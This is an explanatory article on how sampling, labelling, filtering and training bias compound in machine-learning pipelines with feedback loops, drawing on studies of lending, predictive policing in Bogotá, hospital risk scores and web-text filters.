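# How Bias Compounds in Data Pipelines Whose Outputs Feed Back into Collection and Analysis

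## What is a data pipeline, and how does its output return to its input?

A data pipeline is the sequence of steps by which an organisation turns events into records, and records into predictions, decisions and findings. Banks use pipelines to decide who gets a loan, and video platforms use them to choose what to show next. Many pipelines now contain a machine-learning model, a statistical rule that a computer fits to past examples and then applies to new cases. Any step can introduce bias, a systematic error that pushes data, predictions or conclusions in one direction, often to the disadvantage of a group of people. In many pipelines, the decisions also influence what the organisation records next. When a pipeline's output changes the input to one of its earlier stages in this way, the result is a feedback loop. Bias can then return to the stage where it began and grow.

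Collecting more data reduces the error from random noise but not the error from bias. Suppose clerks type incomes from paper forms into a database. Their typing errors make incomes too high as often as too low, so the errors roughly cancel over thousands of forms. But if the form has no field for earnings from self-employment, the recorded income of every self-employed applicant will be too low, however many forms are collected.

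### One lender's pipeline

Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, trace a hypothetical loan-approval system from the first records to everyday use. A lender wants to predict which applicants will repay. It starts by choosing a target population, say the adults of one state, and sampling records from part of it, often people who have borrowed before. The sample then leaves out people who never applied for credit. Sampling bias is a mismatch between the cases in the data and the population they represent.

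In the measurement step, the lender describes each person by features such as income, occupation and number of credit cards. It also records a label, the answer the model should learn to predict, which here is whether the person paid back a past loan. Often nobody can record the thing that matters, so the pipeline uses a proxy label, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. For example, "missed no payment in the first year" might stand in for "could afford the loan", as arrests stand in for crime in police data. Staff then drop incomplete files, fill gaps in credit histories and merge occupations into broad classes. A seemingly neutral rule that drops everyone with less than five years of credit history disproportionately removes young people and those who recently arrived in the country.

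Suresh and Guttag's imaginary team then trains the model. Of its 1,000 finished records, it uses 600 to fit the model, 100 to choose between versions and 300 for a final test. The model gives each new applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the lender sets a threshold to turn the score into a decision, which staff may overrule. Months later, analysts study the loan book and report default rates by region or trade. Managers use those reports when they set the next threshold or plan the next advertising campaign.

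The decision stage leaves gaps in the records. A lender, for example, learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Outcomes that exist only for the cases a decision selected are called selective labels. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses simulations and data from real micro-loans to study their effect on credit scoring. Selective labels distort both training and testing. The model trains on accepted applicants, who differ from the people it will have to score. It is also tested on accepted applicants, and because an earlier model picked them as the safest, the test overstates how well the new model will do.

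Outcomes can also be missing in a pattern that the model cannot detect. A loan officer may turn down an applicant with a good score because of a county court judgment (a British court's record of an unpaid debt). If the judgment is not among the model's features, whether an outcome is missing depends on something outside the data. Kozodoi and colleagues write this condition as P(a | X, y) ≠ P(a | X), where X stands for the applicant's features, y for repayment or default, and a for whether the lender ever observes y. Even among applicants with identical features, those whose outcomes the lender sees repay at a different rate from the rest. One old shortcut is to fill in the missing labels with the existing model, so that rejected applicants with scores on the wrong side of a cutoff enter the next training set as defaulters. The new model is then trained on any mistakes in these labels as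 if they were observed outcomes.

### Measuring the harm to a group

Researchers have proposed many ways to put a number on unequal treatment. A common one comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Their criterion, equal opportunity, concerns only the people who deserve a yes: those who would repay should have the same chance of getting a loan whichever group they belong to. The equal opportunity gap is the difference between groups in how often a model correctly recognises such true cases. With invented figures:

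Group A: 1,000 applicants would repay, the model approves 800 of them: 800 / 1,000 = 80%
Group B: 500 applicants would repay, the model approves 300 of them: 300 / 500 = 60%

The gap is 20 percentage points. It does not depend on Group B's smaller size or on the number of people in either group who would default.

The lender could not find this figure in its own records. It has repayment records for the 800 and the 300 who got loans, but none for the 200 good borrowers it refused in each group. Everyone with a repayment record was approved, so the recorded approval rate is 100% in both groups and the recorded gap is zero.

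The measure has two other limits that matter for a pipeline with many stages. First, it treats the label as the truth. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) point out in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that a model that meets such a criterion with re-arrest as its label is equally accurate across groups at predicting policing. Second, the size of a gap does not show what caused it. Hardt and colleagues construct two situations, one in which the best score draws on group membership and one in which it draws only on a feature, such as wealth, that differs between groups. The statistics linking score, group and outcome are identical in both, so no test that uses only those three can tell the situations apart.

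### Seven places where harm can enter

The remedy for a harm depends on where in the pipeline it originates, so Suresh and Guttag sort harms by stage. They imagine a medical researcher whose model misses heart attacks in women more often than in men. She adds records of more female patients, and the model improves because the original data included too few women. Her colleague sees a similar problem in his model for rating job applicants, which gives women unfairly low scores. He adds more women to the data too, but the model does not improve, because its labels are ratings by human assessors and the new ratings have the same bias as the old ones.

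Their framework names seven sources.

| Source of harm | Stage | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The world, before collection | Accurate data reflect an unequal state of affairs | Models of word meaning tie "nurse" to women and "engineer" to men |
| Representation bias | Choice of population, sampling | Some groups are scarce in the data | About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, come from the United States and 1% from China |
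| Measurement bias | Choice of features and labels | A proxy fits some groups worse than others | Closer monitoring at one factory turns up more errors there |
| Aggregation bias | Model design | One model serves groups for whom the same feature means different things | General language tools misread song lyrics in young Chicagoans' tweets as aggression |
| Learning bias | Training | The training goal favours common cases | Shrinking a model costs most accuracy on rare cases |
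| Evaluation bias | Testing | The test data lack the people the model will meet | Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of two standard sets of face images |
| Deployment bias | Use | People use the model for a job it was not built for | Courts use a forecast of reoffending to help set the length of a sentence |

The first row fits awkwardly with a definition of bias as error, since the data may be correct. Suresh and Guttag include it because their subject is harm, and a faithful record of past discrimination can still produce harmful decisions. The categories can also overlap. A lender may have few records from one region (representation), and the records it does have may also be lower in quality (measurement).

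More recently, Darapaneni and colleagues added feedback itself as a source of bias, along with two sources found in newer AI systems: bias in which documents a system retrieves before it answers, and bias in what it stores about a person. If an AI agent stores a guess such as "likely low income" in its memory, that guess can affect every later dealing with that person, even though no official record ever contained it.

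### One pass and many rounds

Errors from different stages compound because later stages act on data that earlier ones have already distorted. This can happen within a single pass. Suppose a group contains 1,000 people who would repay a loan. The lender's sampling reaches half of them, and a fault in the records marks one in ten of those as defaulters. The model then trains on 450 good borrowers from that group, a combined loss of 55%, while the sampling team knows of a 50% shortfall and the records team knows of a 10% error rate.

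For bias to compound over rounds, a model's output must also affect the data used to train the next model. A round is one full pass of the loop, from collecting data to retraining on data the last model helped produce. If the model that saw only 450 good borrowers approves fewer people from the group, fewer of the group's repayments reach the next training set. The second round then starts with worse data than the first, even though nobody has made a new mistake.

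*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) applies the terms "open-loop" and "closed-loop", which come from the engineering of systems that change over time, to decision-making with machine learning. The paper represents the pipeline as a chain of functions. A sampling function s draws an individual from the world, and g gives that person's real attributes, θ. Then r turns the attributes into observable features, x, and t turns the same attributes into an outcome, y. The model f computes a prediction from x, and a rule h converts the prediction into a decision, d. An open-loop system ends with the decision, while in a closed-loop system the decision alters one of the earlier parts of the chain.

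Retraining alone does not close the loop. A weather service may refit its model every night on the day's temperatures, but its forecasts affect neither the temperatures nor whether they are recorded. Pagan and colleagues classify this as an open loop with memory. A lender that retrains on its own loan book does close the loop, because each approval decision determines whether a new loan is added to the data.

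### From emergent bias to five kinds of loop

In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided bias in computer systems into three kinds: preexisting bias, which comes from social institutions; technical bias, which comes from the limits of the machinery; and emergent bias, which appears only in use, after the designers have finished their work. The third category could include feedback, but they did not describe how a model's results might shape the data it later learns from. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google did so in 2015 in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a paper about the cost of maintaining machine learning software. They described direct feedback loops, in which a model influences the selection of its own future training data, and hidden ones, in which two systems influence each other through the world. For example, one system might choose the products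 on a web page and another the reviews beside them. If the first improves, users click differently on what the second displays. The two systems can also belong to different companies, as with the trading models of rival investment firms. Sculley and colleagues treated these loops as a maintenance problem rather than a fairness problem. They worried that nobody could predict how a model would behave before its release, and that loops are hardest to notice when they work slowly, as they may when a model is updated infrequently.

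Pagan and colleagues went further and sorted loops by the component that the decision alters. They found five.

In a *sampling* loop, the decision changes whose data the pipeline later collects. Speech-recognition products work less well for people with foreign accents. Some of them stop using the products, and the makers then collect recordings mainly from native speakers. Pagan and colleagues simulated a similar process on a video platform with 1,000 users in two groups of nearly equal size, one of them on average less interested in a particular video. Users who got no recommendation left, and newcomers joined each group in proportion to its current share. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had fallen from 504 members to 89. The rule for newcomers accounts for much of the decline, so the figure illustrates a mechanism and is not an estimate for any real platform.

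An *individual* loop changes the person, θ. For example, a news site that keeps recommending articles of one political leaning may shift what its readers believe. A *feature* loop changes the observable description, x, and can leave the person the same. Credit scores are the usual example. A borrower's score rises after repayment and falls after default, while a refused applicant has no loan that could change the score. The two loops are hard to separate in practice. Pagan and colleagues note that many researchers model a change in people's real qualifications when they mean only a change in the recorded features.

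The *model* loop runs through the training data. Employers learn how well people work only by hiring them, so a hiring model never receives the records that would show it had rejected someone good. Selective labels have the same effect in lending, where lenders observe repayment only on the loans they grant. The standard example is police patrols, which record crime where they go. An *outcome* loop changes the result, y, before anyone observes it. For example, a lender judges an applicant risky and grants the loan at a higher interest rate. The larger instalments make default more likely, and a default is then recorded as evidence that the applicant was risky. The loop closes only if someone reuses that outcome, for instance to retrain the model.

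Each loop affects particular types of bias in Suresh and Guttag's list. According to Pagan and colleagues, sampling and model loops affect representation bias, individual loops affect historical bias, and feature and outcome loops affect measurement bias. Some loops reduce the bias they affect rather than increase it.

All five loops can run at once in lending. A refusal may discourage others from applying, harm the applicant's finances, leave the credit score unchanged and keep a record out of the training data. The price of an approved loan changes the odds that the borrower repays it. Baumann (2025) observes in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* that many fairness audits examine a model's outputs at a single moment. Such an audit would miss all of these effects. Research on the loops is also uneven. Of the 24 papers Pagan and colleagues reviewed, 14 dealt with feature loops,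 five with model loops and one with outcome loops.

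## How do errors in sampling and labelling combine before a model is trained?

Sampling, measurement, labelling and filtering can each distort the data on one group more than another before anyone trains a model. These errors can combine within a group, as they did for the lender whose sampling and record-keeping together lost 55% of one group's good borrowers. They can also make two groups appear to differ when they don't.

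### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the same illness. Clinics examine half of group A and a quarter of group B without knowing who is ill, so they see 50 ill people from A and 25 from B. Doctors recognise the illness in 90% of the ill people they see from A but only 60% of those from B, perhaps because they learned the symptoms from patients like those in A.

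| | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100 | 100 | 1:1 |
| People examined | 500 | 250 | 2:1 |
| True cases among them | 50 | 25 | 2:1 |
| Cases recorded | 45 | 15 | 3:1 |

The sampling ratio of 2:1 and the labelling ratio of 1.5:1 (90% to 60%) have multiplied to 3:1 between groups that are equally ill. In symbols:

recorded cases = N × p × s × r

Here N is the size of the group, p the share who are true cases, s the share examined, and r the share of examined cases that the labellers recognise. When N and p are the same in groups A and B, the ratio of recorded cases in A to those in B is (s for A / s for B) × (r for A / r for B).

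An analyst who knows how many people the clinics examined can divide the number of diagnosed cases by that number, which gives 45 / 500 = 9% for A and 15 / 250 = 6% for B. The true rate is 10% in both groups. The division corrects the sampling error but not the labelling error, because nobody has counted the cases that the doctors missed.

Even the sampling correction works only if illness doesn't affect who the clinics examine. Suppose people in B visit a clinic only when they feel unwell, so the 250 people examined include 60 of the 100 cases. The doctors record 36 of those cases, and dividing by 250 gives 14.4%, which is now too high.

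Two errors can also cancel. With the original sampling but labelling rates of 45% in A and 90% in B, the expected number of recorded cases is 50 × 0.45 = 22.5 in A and 25 × 0.90 = 22.5 in B. The totals are equal, as they should be, so comparing only the totals would reveal neither error. But if the analyst corrects for the sampling by dividing by the number examined, the rates are 4.5% and 9%, and illness looks twice as common in group B as in group A. Correcting only the sampling error makes the comparison worse because the labelling error is no longer offset.

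A and B also failed in different ways, which the equal totals don't show. In A, doctors missed the illness in about 27 of the ill people they examined. In B, they missed it in only two or three, but 75 ill people never saw a doctor.

The simple multiplication assumes that labellers only miss cases. If the doctors in the first version also marked 2% of healthy people as ill, they would add 9 false cases in A and 4.5 in B, and the ratio would fall from 3:1 to about 2.8:1.

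### Crimes that nobody reports

A crime enters police records through two similar steps, in which someone reports it and an officer then records it. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) gives Kensington as an example. Middle-class complaints there tended to pass both steps. Police tended to reject complaints from white working-class residents, while racially mixed communities were less willing to complain, so both groups end up with too few crimes on record. The paper treats the two steps as one because separate figures are almost impossible to get from local police.

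The reporting step alone can seriously distort a forecast. Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur so that police can patrol there. Critics often object to its use of arrest data, which depend on where officers already patrol. Vendors such as PredPol replied that they do not use arrests, and another vendor, Azavea, said its crime data came from victims' reports. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) tested whether using victims' reports avoids the problem.

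They used a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, which asked whether respondents had been victims of a crime and whether they had told the police. In the first half of 2014, the share of residents who had been victims ranged from 5% to 18% across the city's 19 urban districts. The share of victims who reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33%. These differences are large enough to reverse the order of two districts:

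Usaquén: 180 victims per 1,000 residents × 13% = about 23 reports
Kennedy: 130 victims per 1,000 residents × 28% = about 36 reports

Akpinar and her co-authors then simulated six years of crime, matched to each district's population and survey figures. In their simulation, as in PredPol's published method, one crime raises the chance of another nearby soon afterwards, much as an earthquake triggers aftershocks. They deleted crimes at random until the share left in each district matched its surveyed reporting rate, then fitted one forecasting model to all the crimes and another to the reported crimes only. For each of 189 days, they took the 50 one-kilometre squares with the highest predicted crime as each model's hotspots. They repeated the whole exercise 50 times.

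The model given all crimes placed about the right number of hotspots in each district. The model given only reported crimes placed, on average, 20.4% of the true number in Usaquén and 126.1% in Kennedy. Kennedy's percentage is about six times Usaquén's, although its reporting rate is only about 2.2 times as high. The cutoff helps explain the difference because a square that slips from 50th to 51st place is no longer a hotspot. A square in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15% of victims report, needed 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy before the model would select it. A much simpler model, a moving average of past crimes in each square, produced similar disparities.

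No patrol in the simulation affected what victims reported or what the model learned. The whole error came from the missing reports.

Akpinar and colleagues also tried to correct the predictions by dividing each one by its district's reporting rate. This brought the number of hotspots in each district closer to the true number, but the model often chose the wrong squares. A district-wide rate scales up every square by the same factor, but underreporting varies between squares. A full correction would need representative surveys in hundreds of small areas. Existing surveys are a poor guide to reporting rates even at district level, because they generally record where victims live, not where the crimes took place.

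The errors did not follow wealth in any simple way. Usaquén, one of Bogotá's richest districts, got far too few hotspots, while Kennedy, a working- and lower-class district, got too many. The pattern may differ in other cities. The simulation held reporting rates fixed and left out any deterrent effect of patrols.

Some later work does not account for uneven reporting. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), set in Baltimore, applies one reporting rate to every neighbourhood and lists this among its limitations. A uniform rate cancels out of the ratio between neighbourhoods, so the simulation cannot show the effect found for Bogotá. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) tries to find suspect records without a survey by comparing each area's reporting profile with those of areas with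 similar crime patterns. An auditor can use a mismatch to decide where to look, but not to estimate how much crime is missing from the records.

### A label that fits one group worse

The Bogotá records were incomplete, but even a complete and accurate dataset can measure the wrong thing. Suresh and Guttag describe three ways a proxy label can fail. It may be too simple, as when a grade average is used to measure success at university. People may apply it differently to different groups, as at the closely monitored factory. Or it may be less accurate for one group, as when diagnoses are used to measure who has a condition that doctors often miss in that group.

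The best-known case comes from American health care, where health systems use commercial software to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. Unusually for outside researchers, they could see the software's inputs, its predictions and the label its makers had trained it on. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they were above the 97th percentile of risk, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

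The software was meant to find patients with the greatest health needs, but its label was the total cost of a patient's care. It predicted cost well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients' care went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients' care $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. Their blood pressure, blood sugar and other test results were worse, and at the 97th percentile they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

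The software did not use race as an input. The bias came from the label, because equal need had not led to equal spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, spending was $1,801 a year lower for Black patients than for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. The software would have passed an audit that checked its predictions only against recorded costs.

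To estimate the harm, they simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used each patient's actual illnesses, which cannot be known in advance. In a more practical test, the team trained three new models in the same way on the same hospital data, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

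| Label used in training | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The model became somewhat worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding ill ones.

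The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. More records with the old label would not have helped, as with the hiring model trained on biased ratings.

The better label, a count of chronic conditions, is still a proxy because it includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. Black patients in the hospital's data had fewer outpatient visits a year than White patients (4.3 against 4.9). If fewer visits led to missed diagnoses, the true difference in illness was larger than the recorded one.

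### Filters that remove some people's language

Filtering is often the last step before training, and it can remove what a researcher wants to measure. *Social Data* (2019), a review of research on online behaviour, gives a hypothetical example in which a study tests whether self-esteem rises with age, but a text filter accidentally deletes the words people use to express confidence. Radford and Joseph (2020) describe a real case in *Theory In, Theory Out*. Researchers often use software to discard tweets that are not in English, and common tools often fail to recognise African-American English as English, so the resulting studies leave out many of the people who write it.

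Filters matter most for language models, because developers collect huge numbers of web pages to train these models and discard many of them. One common type, the quality filter, is a classifier that scores each page by how closely it resembles text the developers consider good. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the quality filter OpenAI had used for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. They trained it to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from random web pages, and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools, and from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas, tended to score higher.

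Subject and style also affected the scores. Among opinion pieces, one entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than one about food, other things being equal. Using "I" or "you" lowered a score by about 5 points. The scores did not match ratings of factual accuracy or literary prizes, so they are hard to defend as a general measure of quality. The school newspapers were not a random sample, because they all used the same website template.

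*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) searched 12 training collections for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many African Americans use. One of the collections, C4, exists in versions with and without a block list that removes any page containing a listed word. By the paper's counts, the list removed about 8% of all documents, but about 37% of those that a classifier had identified as African American Language (447,032 fell to 280,604). Other documents were therefore about 1.5 times as likely to be kept. In the worked example, a third error of that size would turn 3:1 into about 4.4:1.

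The 37% figure depends on a classifier that identifies the dialect poorly. Three native speakers checked a sample and found features of African American Language in 45% of the texts that the classifier rated 50% to 60% likely to contain it, but in only 23% of those it rated above 90%. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The block list also filtered out some unwanted text, since the version without it had a higher proportion of texts that the speakers considered stereotyped or unsuitable for a model to produce.

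Newer filters show a similar tendency. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters that use models instead of word lists, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with White Americans. Most of the 16 gave higher scores to transcripts of everyday conversation in the dialect than to song lyrics and tweets in it. But such transcripts are rare on the web, so filters seldom have any to keep. The choice of sources may therefore matter more than the filters.

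Filters can also have opposite biases. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on web text that mentioned identifiable people. A list of sexual words removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men, while a quality filter modelled on popular web articles removed 33.1% and 44.6%, respectively. If a developer used both filters, the losses would be at most 37.3% for the women and at least 44.6% for the men. Women would then make up a larger share of these mentions than they did in the raw text, even though the word list is biased against them.

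### Labellers who disagree

Whether a filter has made a mistake depends on what people think it should remove. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), two linguistics students judged 500 sentences from the web. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters had flagged. One flagged sentence described how to examine a wart. The researchers had chosen many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so the percentage does not apply to web text in general.

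In the same study, the list of sexual words flagged 61.4% of sentences that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men. The figures were 76.8% for transgender people and 48.5% for cisgender people (those whose gender matches the sex recorded at birth). The difference was slightly reversed for a list of racist and misogynist slurs, at 3.5% and 5.7%. At least one of four filters had already flagged each of these sentences, so the rates do not show how much ordinary text about each group the filters remove.

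The two students gave the same answer for 85% of the sentences. That sounds high, but both usually voted to keep a sentence, so they would often have agreed by chance. Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The students' kappa was 0.46, which implies that they would have agreed on about 72% of the sentences by chance alone.

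Choosing labellers who know a dialect helps with some questions more than others. The three native speakers in the study by Deas and colleagues agreed well on whether a text had features of African American Language (kappa 0.75). Their kappa was only 0.19 on whether a text was appropriate for a language model to produce, and −0.02, no better than chance, on whether it reinforced a stereotype.

Disagreement of this kind can become bias when a pipeline stores only the majority's answer and most of the labellers share the same misreading. Adding labellers to a majority vote reduces error only when each is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose each labeller has a 30% chance of wrongly calling a harmless dialect post offensive, independently of the others. A majority vote of three reduces the chance of error to 22%, and a vote of eleven reduces it to 8%. But if most labellers do not know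 the dialect and each has a 60% chance of error, a vote of three raises it to 65% and a vote of eleven to 75%.

Such labels can also affect datasets that the labellers never saw. Developers train toxicity classifiers on people's judgements and then use the classifiers to filter web text. Stranisci and colleagues cite research showing that hate speech classifiers reproduce their labellers' stereotypes. When a classifier like this filters text, a labelling error in one dataset becomes a sampling error in the next. The error is also hard to trace when developers don't release the scripts needed to reproduce the filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and their training data, and found that developers had released most of the models without these scripts.

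## Can training make a bias larger than it was in the data?

Training can add to whatever skew sampling, labelling and filtering have left in the data. Researchers call it bias amplification when a model's predictions are more skewed than the data it learned from. This can happen before any output is fed back into the pipeline.

### Picking the likeliest label

One simple cause is the rule for choosing a single label when a model is uncertain. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, imagine a set of photographs of women who work in health care. Nothing in the pictures shows which women are doctors and which are nurses, but two thirds of the pictures are labelled "nurse" and one third "doctor". A model can therefore learn only that any such picture has a two-thirds chance of being labelled "nurse". Most classifiers output the most likely label, so one trained on these pictures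 would label every new picture of this kind "nurse". A model that instead samples, drawing each label at random according to the chances it has learned, would output "nurse" about two thirds of the time, as in the data.

Picking the likeliest label is the usual choice because it makes fewer mistakes:

Always "nurse": 2/3 = 67% correct
Sampling: (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 5/9 = 56% correct

A developer who compared the two on accuracy alone would choose the one that never recognises a doctor.

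In practice, only some of the pictures will be ambiguous. If their share is a, a model that picks the most likely label for them and labels the rest correctly will label 2/3 + a/3 of all pictures "nurse". With half of the pictures ambiguous, the share labeled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%.

Labelling errors can make this worse. Suppose there are 150 women doctors and 150 women nurses, again indistinguishable in their pictures, and labellers record 50 of the doctors as nurses. The share of nurses is then 50% in reality, 67% in the labels and 100% in the predictions. Three wrong labels could be enough to produce the same predictions, since they would give "nurse" a majority of 153 to 147. But if the pictures did show who was a doctor, the same rule would correct the labellers' mistakes. Two thirds of the doctors would have the right label, so the model would label all 150 of them "doctor".

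Real classifiers are often less extreme. Taori and Hashimoto draw on earlier research which found that a classifier trained until it fits every example, including the mislabelled ones, can behave like a sampler even though it outputs only the most likely label. Roughly, it gives an ambiguous new picture the label of a similar picture it has memorised, and two thirds of those memorised pictures are labelled "nurse".

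The same choice arises when a model writes text. Taori and Hashimoto trained GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, to complete sentences from the web. With beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, the completions contained an average of 2.5 quotation marks, a symptom of repetitive text, compared with 0.4 with sampling. But about 14.5% of completions were toxic with either method, compared with 23% of the original text, so on this measure the model was less skewed than its data.

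### The first measurements

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced a widely used way to measure amplification. They trained a model to identify both the activity in a picture and whether the person doing it was a man or a woman. For an activity that the training data associate with women, the calculation is:

women's share = pictures with a woman / (pictures with a woman + pictures with a man)
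amplification = women's share in the predictions − women's share in the training data

For an activity associated with men, the measure uses the men's share instead of the women's. Women appeared in 66% of the training pictures of cooking and in 84% of the model's predictions for new pictures, an amplification of 0.18. Amplification averaged 0.050 across 212 activities and 0.036 across 66 kinds of object in a second image collection. It was larger where the data were already more skewed, averaging 0.072 among activities in which one gender had more than 70% of the pictures. Only 46% of the activities showed any amplification, so the average is a poor guide to any single activity.

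Taori and Hashimoto later trained a similar model on the first collection. For activities in which 60% to 80% of the people were women, women made up an average of 70% of the people in the data and 90% in the model's predictions. They also proved a limit on how far such a skew can grow over many rounds if people keep adding their own labels.

### Separating two kinds of error

The 2017 measure can give the wrong answer when one group is much more common than the other. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) gives the example of ovens in the second collection. Men appear in 56% of the oven pictures, so the measure treats ovens as associated with men. But the collection has about 2.5 times as many men as women, so women are overrepresented in the oven pictures. The model exaggerated this link between women and ovens, but the measure recorded a 0.10 fall in bias.

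The measure also combines two different errors. A model may predict a keyboard because it has detected a man, or predict a man because it has detected a keyboard. Men made up 70% of the people in the training pictures with keyboards and 83% in the predictions. Wang and Russakovsky found that the model predicted too few keyboards in pictures of men, but predicted a man too often, in 78% of the pictures that actually contained a keyboard. The error was therefore mainly in its gender predictions.

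Their directional measure calculates the two effects separately. A stands for the group and T for the task, such as recognising a keyboard:

A → T: P(model predicts T, given A) − P(T is true, given A)
T → A: P(model predicts A, given T) − P(A is true, given T)

If the group and the task occur together less often than they would by chance, the sign is reversed, so a positive number always means the model has strengthened the existing pattern. The final score is the average over all groups and tasks.

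For example, suppose 30 of 40 women in a dataset are painting and 10 of 40 men are. A model predicts painting for 36 of the women and 6 of the men. For women, the predicted rate minus the rate in the data is 90% − 75% = 15 points. For men it is 15% − 25% = −10 points, which counts as +10 because men already painted less often than women in the data and the model widened that gap. The A → T amplification is the average, 12.5 points.

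Much of the amplification in the object data arose because the model labelled 75.6% of people as men, when the true figure was 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the cutoff for that decision so that the model predicted men at the right overall rate, amplification on the 2017 measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. A more elaborate correction designed by Zhao and colleagues had only reduced it to 0.021.

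A remedy can also reduce one kind of error and increase the other. When Wang and Russakovsky completely masked the people in the pictures, A → T amplification fell from 0.001 to −0.005, since the model had less information about gender to use when predicting objects. But T → A amplification rose from 0.027 to 0.049, because the model had to predict gender from the surroundings.

No measure of amplification can detect a bias that a model copies exactly. Wang and Russakovsky also examined COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Amplification was close to zero at almost every cutoff, but the share of people wrongly classed as high risk differed greatly between two racial groups.

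### Model size, data and training time

*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall et al., 2022) used datasets with controlled bias to find out when amplification occurs. The researchers sorted pictures of objects into two arbitrary classes and inverted the colours of more pictures in one class than in the other. Inversion stood in for an attribute such as gender. It was easy to detect and unrelated to the object, but correlated with the correct class.

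Small and large models amplified the bias more than medium-sized ones. Hall and colleagues suggest that small models can use only the easiest clue, the inversion, while large models can also learn to recognise the objects but still use the inversion to become more confident. Adding training data beyond a certain point reduced amplification. Very small training sets also produced little amplification, probably because the models memorised accidental details instead of learning the correlation.

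Overconfidence was a weaker predictor of amplification. A model is overconfident if, for example, fewer than 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. Among larger models, amplification rose with overconfidence, but among smaller ones amplification fell as overconfidence rose.

Amplification was strongest early in training, when the models relied on inversion and had not yet learned much about the objects. When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the model predicted inversion and the type of object became the group, early training reduced the bias instead. In another test, they blended two pictures, one that determined the class and one that determined the group. Amplification appeared mainly when the group picture was more visible. A model is therefore most likely to amplify a bias when group membership is easier to recognise than the thing it is supposed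 to predict.

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, approach the question mathematically, with a different definition. They ask whether training one model on two groups makes the difference in error between them larger than it would be if each group had its own model:

amplification = gap in error with one shared model / gap in error with separate models

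If separate models have error rates of 10% and 14% (a gap of 4 points) and a shared model has error rates of 11% and 19% (a gap of 8 points), amplification is 8/4 = 2. A value above 1 means that sharing a model widened the gap.

The theory covers ridge regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features and penalises large weights. Subramonian and colleagues added a step for varying the model's size. They found that amplification can exceed 1 even when the groups are the same size and the data contain no misleading shortcut like the inverted colours. In their example, the same features relate to the outcome differently in each group, but both groups share a model with only one set of weights.

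In the cases studied, models with more adjustable weights than training examples generally widened the gap, while smaller models generally narrowed it. With a strong penalty or very short training, the ratio stayed close to 1. This is compatible with Hall and colleagues' finding that amplification was greatest early in training, because they measured how skewed the predictions were, while the theory concerns differences in error. Stopping training early could therefore improve one measure and worsen the other.

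Training one model on both groups can even narrow the gap when labelling errors are uneven. Subramonian and colleagues trained image classifiers on handwritten digits coloured red or green, with wrong labels on 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. Models trained separately on each colour did much worse on green than on red. A single model trained on both had similar error rates for each colour, because it could learn the shapes from the cleaner red examples and apply them to the green ones. The theory covers only simple linear models, and Subramonian and colleagues caution that some mechanisms may differ in more complex networks.

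### Do image generators amplify bias?

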